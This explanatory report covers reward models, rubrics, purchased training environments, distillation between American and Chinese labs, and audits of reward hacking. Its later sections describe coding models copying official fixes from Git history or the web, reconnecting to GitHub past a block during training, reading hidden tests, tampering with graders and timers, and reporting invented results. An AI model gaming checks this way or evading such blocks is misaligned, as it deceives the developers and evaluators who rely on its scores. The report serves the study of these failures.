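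Self-principled critique tuning therefore trains the judge to write better principles and critiques, in two stages. The first stage fine-tunes the judge on successful judgements. A model judges each set of answers several times, and the researchers discard every judgement that does not rank the known best answer first. They also drop questions that the model judged correctly every time, which are too easy. For some judgements they reveal the best answer in the prompt, but the model then sometimes takes a shortcut in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks.

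The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO in its original form. The judge writes a group of judgements on the same answers. A judgement earns +1 if it scores the known best answer strictly above all the others, and −1 otherwise. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages, because GRPO normalises rewards within each group. The researchers strengthened the drift penalty, which DAPO's developers had dropped a month earlier, to keep the output in the right format and avoid severe biases. They gave no reward for following the format.

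As with R1's rule-based rewards, the reward depends only on the result, so a critique that picks the right answer for a bad reason gets the same +1 as a sound one. The known best answers can come from any preference dataset, so the judge also learns the preferences of the people or models that chose them.

The trained judge can improve its verdict by judging the same answers repeatedly and adding up the scores. The researchers shuffle the answers each time so that their order doesn't matter. They also train a second, narrower model, the meta reward model, to predict whether a given judgement is correct, and count only the judgements it rates highest. For example, if four judgements give answer A scores of 7, 5, 8 and 6, and answer B scores of 6, 8, 5 and 8, B wins by 27 to 26. If the meta reward model keeps only the first and third judgements, A wins by 15 to 11.

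The main version of the judge started from Gemma-2-27B, so a Chinese laboratory built it on an American model. Liu and colleagues report these average scores across their tests of reward models:

| Judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's judge without principles | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek's judge, one judgement | 69.9 |
| Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek's judge, 32 judgements | 71.0 |
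| GPT-4o | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek's judge, 32 judgements and the meta reward model | 72.8 |

Writing critiques did not help on comparisons where one answer is verifiably correct. There, a conventional reward model that the researchers trained on the same Gemma model scored 66.7, against 59.8 for a single judgement from the new judge and 63.2 for the full system. The researchers list reinforcement learning with such judges as future work, so the paper shows that DeepSeek had a good judge in April 2025, but not that DeepSeek used it to train any product.

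### Rubrics at Scale AI and Moonshot

Another way to grade open-ended work is to write a checklist, or rubric, for each question. In July 2025 researchers at Scale AI, an American data company, published *Rubrics as Rewards*, which turns the checklist into a number:

reward = Σ_j w_j·c_j / Σ_j w_j.

Here c_j is 1 if a judge model marks item j as satisfied and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the item's weight. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain has three items: telling the user to seek urgent care (weight 1), naming the likely causes (weight 1) and using plain language (weight 0.3). An answer that satisfies only the first and third scores 1.3/2.3, or 0.57.

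The researchers used GRPO to train a Qwen2.5 model on medical and scientific questions, combining an American reward with a Chinese optimizer and a Chinese starting model. A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model because anyone can read its items, but it can still reward the wrong behavior. If many medical rubrics give points for recommending urgent care, a model can earn them by recommending it in every answer, including answers about minor problems such as dry skin.

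Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 came out in the same month, so neither group could have learned the technique from the other's paper. Kimi K2 acts as its own judge, comparing its answers in pairs against three sets of rubrics. One covers general values such as clarity, another contains rules against known tricks, and Moonshot's annotators wrote the third for particular kinds of task. Moonshot also trains the judge on problems with checkable answers while the policy is learning, hoping that better judgement there will carry over to subjective tasks.

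The rules against tricks forbid answers that open by complimenting the user or the question, evidently because Moonshot had noticed that flattery could sway its judge. Moonshot also concedes in its report that the rubrics may favour confident answers even when the question is ambiguous, partly because the rules discourage disclaimers and hedging. A developer who copied the rubrics would also copy this bias.

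### Eight reward models and thirteen manipulations

In June 2026, *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested how often eight existing open reward models prefer the worse of two answers, using 967 pairs. In 548 of the pairs, on law, policy and compliance, the answers are almost equal in length and differ by one planted fault. Two New York attorneys prepared the sound answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each to add the fault, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The other 419 pairs come from an older benchmark of general questions, in which the worse answer might respond to a slightly different prompt or confidently state a falsehood.

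Overall, the eight models preferred the sound answer in 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of pairs, but five of them did worse than the 50 per cent expected by chance on at least one manipulation.

| Reward model | Starting model and size | Sound answer preferred, all pairs (%) | Lowest result on one manipulation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | Qwen3, 0.6B | 67.5 | 33.9, invented court cases |
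| InternLM2-reward | InternLM2, 1.8B | 70.0 | 45.7, answer to an altered instruction |
| RM-Mistral | Mistral, 7B | 71.0 | 43.5, hand-written distractors |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | Llama 3, 8B | 71.8 | 40.0, removed caveats |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | Llama 3.2, 3B | 74.2 | 21.4, removed caveats |
| InternLM2-reward | InternLM2, 20B | 79.9 | 61.4, missing part of a legal test |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | Llama 3.2, 3B | 82.8 | 65.7, superfluous citations |
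| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | Llama 3.1, 8B | 84.1 | 60.9, legal jargon |

GRM-Llama-3.2 had the worst result in the table. It chose the sound answer in only 15 of 70 pairs (21.4 per cent) when the other version had words such as "likely" and "generally" removed. Training a policy against this reward model would strongly encourage it to sound certain. Another manipulation, a form of sycophancy, tilts the legal reasoning towards the outcome the user seems to want. The smaller InternLM2 model chose the sound answer in 51 per cent of these pairs and the larger one in 91 per cent.

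Nationality explains little of this, since Skywork and Shanghai AI Laboratory, both Chinese, made five of the eight models, including the best and the worst. The starting model doesn't explain it either. GRM-Llama-3.2 and one of Skywork's models both started from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, yet Skywork's chose the properly hedged answer in 76 per cent of pairs. The difference must come from the data or methods used to turn Llama into a reward model. All eight models share some weaknesses, though. None reached 80 per cent on removed caveats or on answers that omit part of a legal test.

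These faults can be repaired fairly easily. A reward model of this kind computes its score as w·h, where h is a list of numbers representing the answer and w is a list of weights. The researchers took pairs that had fooled the model and found the average direction in which h moved from the sound answer to the manipulated one. They then subtracted from w between 1.1 and 2.5 times its component in that direction, depending on the model. Subtracting the component once would stop the direction from affecting the score, and subtracting more makes it count against an answer. On the manipulations they targeted, this raised the preference for sound answers by 21.1 percentage points on average. The researchers didn't train any policy on the original or edited reward models, so their results show that a policy could learn to exploit these faults, but not that any did.

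### Training environments for sale

Anyone can use published judges and rubrics, but much of the trade in training environments is private. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives the example of a vendor that builds a working copy of PowerPoint, then hires consultants and designers to write a rubric for good slides. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that a copied website usually costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds to train ChatGPT Agent.

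Coding environments are in the greatest demand. To make one, a vendor takes a bug that engineers have already fixed, restores the code to its earlier state and uses the engineers' own tests as the grader. In SWE-rebench, a public collection that Kourabi and Patel use as their example, a task is valid only if at least one test fails before the real fix and all the failing tests pass after it. An automated pipeline found 21,336 such tasks among 450,000 proposed changes to public code. These checks confirm that the real fix passes the tests, but a false fix could also pass, and a model in training would then be rewarded for it.

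In November 2026 ChinaTalk reported that American companies were selling roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese laboratories, and it found at least nine vendors doing so. The dollar figure appears to be second-hand. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs, who had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It is an estimate of what the six largest Chinese laboratories spend each year with American data-labelling firms, and nobody has published a separate figure for training environments. EconoTimes names the nine vendors as Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible, but adds that the list doesn't establish that all of them sold environments.

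The evidence for particular sales varies:

- **Mercor and Alibaba.** ChinaTalk saw data indicating that Mercor sold Alibaba environments for software engineering. EconoTimes adds that Mercor has published a guide to training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 1,928 tasks, which raised its success rate on 480 separate tasks from 16.1 to 27.3 per cent. The guide doesn't mention a purchase by Alibaba.
- **Surge AI, Moonshot and Z.ai.** Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and to Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, and that these were very important to Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They give no documents in support, so this is an inference by outsiders.
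- **AfterQuery.** ChinaTalk cites a report that Chinese customers supply half of the company's $100 million in annual recurring revenue. The report doesn't say how much of this comes from environments.

Mercor confirms that it has Chinese clients. Its chief executive says they account for less than 1 per cent of revenue and denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (Kulikova, 2026), a Russian summary of Forbes' reporting. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that Forbes had earlier put the share at about 2 per cent for the second quarter of 2026. Its Chinese business may grow, since Mercor plans an Asian office to attract more clients, including Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

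Whether purchased environments spread faults depends mostly on whether both sides buy the same ones. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese laboratories reportedly buy exactly the same environments as Anthropic and OpenAI because they can then be confident that the data is good. Testing an environment takes a lot of computing power, so a buyer saves money by choosing one that a leading laboratory has already tried. But American laboratories sometimes pay four or five times the normal price to keep an environment exclusive, and Kourabi and Patel found that most of the environment companies they list sell under exclusive contracts. This must limit the overlap, although a vendor can still reuse what it learned to build a similar product for another buyer.

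It is also unclear how much Chinese developers rely on these vendors. *The data industry is still immature*, an informal set of notes, reports that Chinese laboratories find bought data relatively poor and usually prefer to build environments themselves. It adds that ByteDance and Alibaba have internal annotation teams. This evidence is weak, but it fits the cautious reading of the half-billion-dollar figure, that environments may be a small part of the total.

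A fault in a purchased environment could affect every developer that trains on it. Suppose a vendor sells a coding task whose tests check only three inputs. A model that returns the three expected outputs without fixing the bug gets full reward. If an American and a Chinese developer both train on the task, GRPO or any other optimizer can reinforce this trick in both models, even if neither developer has read the other's papers. ChinaTalk notes that first versions of environments often have bugs or rubrics that reward the wrong behaviour. An environment that American laboratories have already used may no longer have its obvious faults, so the faults most likely to reach both buyers are those the first buyer didn't notice.

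None of this reporting traces such a fault into two developers' models. Doing so would require knowing which tasks both developers bought and finding both models exploiting the same gap. Environments could also spread through theft. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* discusses a breach at Mercor in March 2026, but it isn't known whether any environments leaked or who obtained them.

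### American answers in Chinese training data

Distillation can pass on a model's behaviour without its graders. In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and concluded that distillation from American models had moved beyond academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Three of the papers show the range:

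- In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They had GPT-4o mini translate them and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
- In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses, then trained smaller Qwen models on them.
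- In February 2026 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems, to help train a smaller model to organise such work.

These papers, written by company or university staff, show that people at Alibaba and Meituan used outputs from American models in research, but not how much of this data went into the companies' main products.

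The practice has led to a diplomatic dispute. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic requires permission for such use. At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, according to Reuters, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some collection of American models' output could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials replied that distillation is a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. In September, the American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

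A US official told Reuters that Washington considers this the main reason Chinese models have caught up so far. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed and named engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes. Both claims are about capability, so they are weak evidence about shared faults. Training on copied answers could make a model much more capable without making it more sycophantic, and a small dataset could change a model's manner while adding little capability.

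Faults could plausibly spread this way too. If the American model tends to agree with users or to write code that only satisfies the tests, the student can pick up the habit from its answers without training against the grader that produced it. Filtering the examples by score doesn't necessarily help, because a developer who keeps only the solutions that pass a set of tests will also keep any that passed by cheating. The type of data probably matters too. Alibaba's general multilingual material seems more likely to pass on a flattering tone than the worked answers from o1, while GPT-4o's plans for agents might pass on its shortcuts.

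Western models could also pick up habits from Chinese ones, since Nvidia and Hugging Face have built training data from R1's outputs. Researchers could test for transfer in either direction by training copies of one model on similar examples from different teacher models, then measuring whether each copy's faults become more like its teacher's. Reuters' review documents the use of answers from American models but reports no such experiment.

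## 2025–2026: coding models on both sides learn to look up the answer

Purchased environments are hard to trace, but many public coding tasks have a known fault that models from both countries exploit. Developers build these tasks from old bugs in public software, and the official fix is often still available, so a model can pass the tests by copying it. American and Chinese developers have both documented this behaviour, and in 2026 several audits measured how often it happens.

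### How the fix gets into the task

Most programmers keep their code in Git, which records every change to a project as a "commit", a snapshot of all the files with a note about what changed. In SWE-bench, the best-known family of benchmarks for coding models, tasks start from a copy of a project as it was just before a bug fix. Many of the coding environments that vendors sell use the same kind of task.

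Resetting a Git project's files to an earlier version doesn't delete the later commits. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, an account of reward hacks by the Western coding-model developer Poolside, explains that a copy of a project includes all its history up to the day it was copied, unless someone removes the later commits. A model can search that history for a commit whose message matches the bug and read the fix.

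Deleting branches and tags is not enough to clean the copy, because they are only names that point to commits, and the commits stay in storage. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that Git keeps these commits until a clean-up routine removes them, and that by default the routine leaves recent ones in place. A model that knows Git well can list them. Even after a thorough clean-up, the original project is still on the internet, newer versions of it may be available as software packages, and the model may remember the fix from pretraining.

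### Why training reinforces a copied fix

The tests score only the finished code. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. One works out the fix, two copy it from the history, and five fail. GRPO gives all three successful attempts the same advantage, +1.29, and each failure −0.77. Training then makes every step of the successful attempts more likely, including the search through the history in two of them.

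Each success gets equal credit, but copying gains more overall because it fails less often. In a group of 20 attempts, ten might copy the answer, with nine passing, while the other ten try to work out the fix, with three passing. Each pass then has an advantage of +0.82 and each failure −1.22. The copying attempts average +0.61 and the honest ones −0.61, so the policy moves towards copying even though every honest success earned full reward. PPO and REINFORCE would also favour the approach that passes more often.

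Developers commonly discard tasks that the model always or never solves, but this filter can keep tasks whose answers the model can find. The filter should remove a bug that the model can't fix without copying the answer. But if the model copies the fix in four out of ten attempts, the bug looks moderately difficult and stays in the training set.

### Claude 4 Sonnet, MiMo and IQuest-Coder

In September 2025 Jacob Kahn, a researcher at Meta, used SWE-bench's public issue tracker to report the leak. In one run, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet was working on a bug in an old version of pytest, a Python testing tool. The model found the fix in the project's later history and applied it.

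Members of the SWE-bench team replied that they had thought their code removed the later history, and they released corrected environments. They called the effect on past scores tiny, though at that point they had made only a quick search and had no automatic way to check old runs. They said only recent models seemed to use the loophole, and one suggested that reward hacking during post-training might be why.

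Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) supports that suggestion with an experiment. After finding the same leak in the official SWE-bench environments, Xiaomi ran reinforcement learning on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in uncleaned environments and counted commands that indicated attempts to read later commits. It reports that the model tended to earn rewards by looking at these commits. Evaluations of finished models can't show where a habit came from, so even a single experiment that tracks a model during training is more useful on this question.

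Counting commands is a crude measure, though, because some of the attempts Xiaomi counted may have been innocent. One command on its list shows the commits on every branch, and Gui treats that command as ordinary engineering practice. For MiMo-V2-Flash itself, Xiaomi cleaned its training environments and says that repeated checks found no reward hacking.

The leak also affected published scores. Around the start of 2026, people discussing the Chinese model IQuest-Coder online worked out that its developer had tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of SWE-bench, without removing later commits from the repositories. The model had looked up the fixes in those commits. The developer had published the records of these runs, and at least one commenter took this as a reason to assume an honest oversight. This evidence comes from an informal discussion of benchmark runs and doesn't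 show whether IQuest-Coder learned the habit in training.

### Alibaba closes one route and the model finds others

Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes what happened after the company removed the leak. Alibaba made this open coding model by training several specialist models and distilling them into one. It trained the software-engineering specialist by reinforcement learning on real bugs, with a reward that depended on whether the model completed the task. Before training, Alibaba removed the branches, tags and link to the original project on GitHub, the website that hosts most public code.

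These precautions worked until the later stages of training, when the model began to restore the link to GitHub, copy the project again or download the relevant pages. Alibaba writes that the model learned these methods on its own as it became more capable, and says it knows of no earlier report of this behavior. Cutting off internet access would have blocked these methods, but Alibaba considered that unreasonable because the model needs to install packages and read documentation.

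The company instead added a rule that blocks any command containing both a link to a code repository and a word associated with network access. The model then gets a message that the action is forbidden. Alibaba inspected runs with the rule in place by hand and concluded that it had effectively eliminated reward hacking. The model's average run also grew from 50 to 130 steps during this training, which Alibaba interprets as a new ability to work on long tasks.

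Both conclusions rest on Alibaba's own inspection, and the rule has a gap. A model could install a newer version of the project as an ordinary package, which needs no link to the repository, and read the corrected code there. The rule also blocks forbidden commands without necessarily discouraging models from trying them. Alibaba describes penalties for badly formatted commands and unfinished runs, but none for blocked commands. If a model tries a blocked command and then fixes the bug honestly, an algorithm such as GRPO, which gives the whole run one advantage, reinforces the blocked command too. This could teach a model to keep looking for answers even if it has never found one, although Alibaba didn't test for that.

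Alibaba also makes tasks by planting new bugs in working code. These tasks are part of a collection of about 800,000 synthetic tasks. No later commit fixes a planted bug, but the correct code may still be public in the original project, so cleaning the history isn't enough to hide the answer for these tasks either.

### Cursor's audit of Western models

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) describes an audit by Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool and its own coding model, Composer 2.5. Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench. The auditor saw the problem and everything the model did, but not whether the run passed.

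In 57 per cent of the runs, the model found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9 per cent, it took the fix from the project's history. Cursor's copies of the benchmark predated SWE-bench's clean-up, so this second figure might be lower with current copies. Among the runs that passed, 63 per cent had retrieved the answer.

In one task, a model went looking for an existing solution after it failed to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing program. The copy of jq installed on the machine was recent enough to include the fix, so the bug didn't appear, and the model inferred that someone had already solved it. In another case, a model obtained the hidden tests and wrote the exact error message they expected into its code.

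Cursor then repeated the tests in a stricter environment. It replaced each project's history with a single commit until scoring, and blocked internet access except to approved package collections. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent and Composer 2.5's from 74.7 to 54.0. The score of the older Claude Opus 4.6 changed by less than one point.

If 63 per cent of Opus 4.8's successes came from copying, that accounts for about 55 of its 87 points, yet its score fell by only 14 points when Cursor blocked the usual routes to the answers. It could apparently have solved around three-quarters of the copied tasks itself. So Opus 4.8 looked up answers even when it wasn't stuck, and a drop in score is a poor measure of how often a model copies.

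Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models hack far more than older ones. That fits the difference between the two versions of Opus, but OpenAI's models don't follow the pattern. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages, the scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 fell by 1.1 to 3.8 points in the stricter environment, depending on the effort setting, and GPT-5.5's scores fell no further than GPT-5.4's. Opus 4.8's scores fell by 3.8 to 9.1 points. Cursor also saw more hacking attempts when it told the model to keep working without stopping.

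Composer 2.5 had the largest gap in the study, and Jain acknowledges that its standard SWE-bench Pro score is not reliable. The post doesn't name the base model Cursor built Composer on. The habit may have come from Cursor's own training or from a model that another company trained.

Other audits found the same behaviour in Western models. Datacurve, a start-up that sells coding data to model developers, built a benchmark called DeepSWE from code changes that average 668 lines, compared with about 120 in SWE-bench. According to Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself*, Datacurve checked how models had passed and found that Claude Opus had read the official fix in the history stored with the task. Datacurve later had to retract some of its scores because its testers had leaked an answer to a model in the same way. Superconductor, a software vendor, describes 12 runs in which a model looked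 for the real fix, ten by xAI's Grok 4.5 and two by Composer 2.5. The counts don't show which model does this more often, but the runs add a third American developer's model to those found doing it.

### Nvidia's audit of Chinese models

In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia tested three Chinese open models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. They ran each model three times per task on SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE, after first removing later commits from every copy of the code. They counted an attempt as a shortcut if the model looked for the fix online, in leftover history or elsewhere on the machine, or if it rebuilt the fix from memory of its training data.

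With internet access, DeepSeek's model tried to look up the answer in 61 per cent of its runs on SWE-bench Multilingual, GLM in 85 per cent and Qwen in 90 per cent. In 72 per cent of Qwen's runs, the attempt succeeded and the solution passed the tests. Without internet access, attempts succeeded much less often but were almost as frequent as before, with Qwen trying in 91 per cent of runs. On DeepSWE, the models attempted shortcuts in 55 to 89 per cent of runs but succeeded in at most 24 per cent, so the habit doesn't depend on an answer being available.

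The three models being tested also judged the runs by majority vote, so each model helped to judge its own. People who checked a sample of Qwen's runs agreed with the majority on 88 per cent of attempts.

Ludwig and colleagues also instructed the models to work only from the supplied project and to avoid online sources, later commits and remembered solutions. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the attempt rate fell to between 9 and 14 per cent. With the internet still on, Qwen's score fell from 89.6 to 76.9 per cent, the same score it got without the instruction when the internet was off. For these models, the instruction removed about as much of the inflated score as turning the internet off did.

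This result supports a defence of the models that programmers often raise, which is that a person assigned a bug would sensibly check whether someone had already fixed it, and a model not told otherwise may be doing the same. The defence applies to searching for a newer version of a program, but not to hidden tests or an error message copied from them. It also doesn't explain the attempts that models still made despite an explicit ban. Those attempts are less certain, however, because human checkers agreed with the panel in only 77 to 89 per cent of cases when the ban was in place, less often than when it wasn't.

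Cursor and Nvidia both used SWE-bench Multilingual, so their results allow a rough comparison. The table gives scores with ordinary instructions. The last column uses unrounded figures.

| Model | Auditor | Score with open access (%) | Score with restricted access (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | Cursor | 76.3 | 76.1 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | Cursor | 77.8 | 74.4 | 3.4 |
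| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | Cursor | 79.0 | 75.2 | 3.8 |
| Composer 2.5 | Cursor | 79.2 | 71.6 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | Cursor | 91.2 | 82.0 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Nvidia | 80.6 | 71.2 | 9.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Nvidia | 87.7 | 75.1 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Nvidia | 89.6 | 76.9 | 12.7 |

Cursor removed the history and most of the web together, while Nvidia had already removed the later history before it cut off the internet completely, including packages and documentation. Some of the larger fall in the Chinese models may therefore come from losing legitimate help. The fall for Opus 4.8 is close to DeepSeek's and far from that of Opus 4.6, although the same company made both Opus models.

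### An environment with no answer to find

Gui, who did part of the work as a doctoral candidate at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, compared Claude Opus 4.8 with eight Chinese models in a single environment. The models worked on 20 tasks from three large projects: the Linux operating system, the video software FFmpeg and the programming toolkit LLVM. Each model ran each task three times. The models could read files but not change them. They had no internet access and no record of later changes to the projects, so any search for the official fix was certain to fail, and Gui could count only attempts to find it.

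Gui sorted the attempts by how far they went beyond where an engineer would normally look. The mildest were looking for later commits by name and requesting the fix from the original project's website. Searching Git's internal storage for nameless commits was more serious, and searching the rest of the machine for a newer copy or hidden tests was the most serious. Unlike Ludwig and colleagues, Gui did not count fixes recalled from training data, so the two studies' rates are not comparable.

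In one run, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had to fix a timing bug in Linux's networking code. It reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that its copy of the code might still contain the fix. It searched that copy's history and internal storage, tried the Linux website, and looked for source code in the machine's package files. When none of this worked, it settled on its own plan. GLM-5.3-Flash, working on a bug in a video decoder, recalled that FFmpeg had fixed it and tried to download the current code. It checked whether the connection was down, looked for later branches, and then worked out the fix by analysis.

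These are Gui's results for the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. A task counts if the model made an attempt in any of its three runs.

| Model | Developer | Tasks with an attempt (of 10) | Tasks with a search of Git's internal storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | Moonshot | 1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 4 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 4 | 1 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Xiaomi | 4 | 1 |
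| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 6 | 1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax | 9 | 1 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniMax | 9 | 6 |

All nine models have a mark for the same FFmpeg task, which concerned a fault in how the software finds its installed components. Gui considers inspecting installed packages ordinary engineering in that case. It was the only mark against Claude and Kimi K2.7 on these ten tasks. Claude had no marks on the ten Linux tasks.

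Gui says the paper does not rank the models, and its design wouldn't support a ranking of countries. Claude is the only Western model because OpenAI's models didn't work with his software. He also left out Alibaba's Qwen models because he couldn't establish how the versions served online relate to the published ones. He chose tasks hard enough to provoke cheating, so the cheating rates are higher than they would be in everyday programming. The Chinese models also differ widely. Kimi K2.7 matched Claude on the FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, while both MiniMax models made attempts on nine of the ten.

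Gui concludes from Claude's results that recent Claude models no longer have the problem users reported in 2025. But Cursor's audit contradicts this, finding that the same version of Opus copied fixes in most of its successful runs. Different test conditions may explain the disagreement. Cursor ran Opus 4.8 at maximum effort on public benchmark tasks with web access, and most of the copying came from the web. Gui used tasks from a private collection and gave the model different instructions and permissions. His sixty clean runs are good evidence of how the model behaves in a sealed, read-only environment, but they don't show that it has stopped copying fixes elsewhere.

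Gui's position is that models made these attempts because they had learned a shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer, and kept using it where nothing leaked. His experiment couldn't test this because he examined finished models and didn't change their training. Xiaomi and Alibaba both saw the behaviour during reinforcement learning, which makes his explanation plausible. But both were training Alibaba models, and neither reported whether a copy trained without leaks would search less.

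The behavior could also come from pretraining text, which is full of programmers who check whether a newer version has fixed their bug. Fine-tuning on another model's recorded work could also pass on that model's searches. Alibaba had a larger Qwen model write example runs for Qwen3-Coder-Next and kept only those that completed their tasks, which wouldn't exclude runs where the model looked up the answer. To separate these causes, a developer would have to train copies of one model in leaky and clean environments, then put both in a sealed environment like Gui's and count their attempts to look up the answer.

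## 2025–2026: reward hacking rates measured side by side

Besides looking up the official fix, a model can cheat on a programming task by rewriting the tests, inventing its results or tampering with the timer that measures its program. In 2025 and 2026 several groups gave models from different developers the same tasks and counted how often they cheated. The rates depend heavily on the test. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran four leading models, two American and two Chinese, on two older benchmarks. All four cheated on at least 78 per cent of the tasks in one benchmark and at most 2 per cent in the other.

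### The first reports

According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), the American non-profit Palisade Research reported in February 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 had both cheated in a chess test. Both an American and a Chinese reasoning model had therefore shown the fault within weeks of R1's release, but it is hard to tell from a single game how often either would cheat at ordinary work.

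In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which concentrated on OpenAI's o3. In one run, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program instead searched the scoring software, while it was running, for the correct answer it had already computed, and returned that. The program also disabled a function the timer relied on, so it appeared to take almost no time. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

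METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it cheated in roughly 30 per cent of runs, including every run of one task. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring program, though the tasks were also harder and the surrounding software differed. Both rates may be serious underestimates, because when METR compared its two ways of finding suspicious runs on another model's runs, each missed cases that the other caught. METR names only OpenAI and Anthropic models, so its report allows no comparison with Chinese ones.

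### Thirteen models on the Reward Hacking Benchmark

Thaman, an independent researcher, tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on longer jobs that they could complete honestly. The tasks fall into four families: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing a damaged dataset. Each has six steps. A grader that the model can't access recomputes the answers, and a separate rule-based check looks for cheating in the record of the run, so a run can be marked both correct and dishonest. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and disagreed with three of the flags. He found no missed cheating in 50 unflagged runs.

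In one example, o3 had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands if done honestly. It came across the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied the answers in two commands. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the program that checked submissions, found that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file with invented results.

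| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks (%) | Exploit rate, hard tasks (%) | Main kinds of exploit on standard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6 | 3.4 | reading leaked answers |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 | reading leaked answers |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8 | 3.6 | reading leaked answers |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 | reading leaked answers, satisfying only the format check |
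| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 | 8.2 | skipping steps, satisfying only the format check |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 | reading leaked answers, coding for the visible tests |
| o1 | 6.8 | 12.4 | skipping steps, tampering with the grader |
| o3-mini | 7.1 | 13.8 | skipping steps, satisfying only the format check |
| o4-mini | 8.4 | 15.2 | skipping steps, tampering with the grader |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 | tampering with the grader, skipping steps |
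| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 | skipping steps, tampering with the grader |

DeepSeek's two models are near opposite ends of the table. R1-Zero cheats about as often as OpenAI's reasoning models and in similar ways, while V3 resembles GPT-4o and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R1-Zero's confidence interval, 10.0 to 18.5 per cent, includes o3's rate, so the results don't show that R1-Zero cheats more than o3.

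The hard tasks have up to ten times as much data as the standard ones, more decoys, and tighter time and memory limits, but offer the same opportunities to cheat. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard tasks, compared with 12 on the standard ones. All 13 models cheated more on the hard tasks, a clear pattern even though the increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are too small to be significant individually. Thaman concludes that a model is more likely to cheat when honest work becomes long compared with the shortcut.

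Thaman also linked steps into chains, and exploit rates rose sharply once a chain reached five steps. He points out that the fifth step is the first one the model can't check itself. But each model ran only five chains of each length, so a single exploit would change its rate for that length by 20 percentage points.

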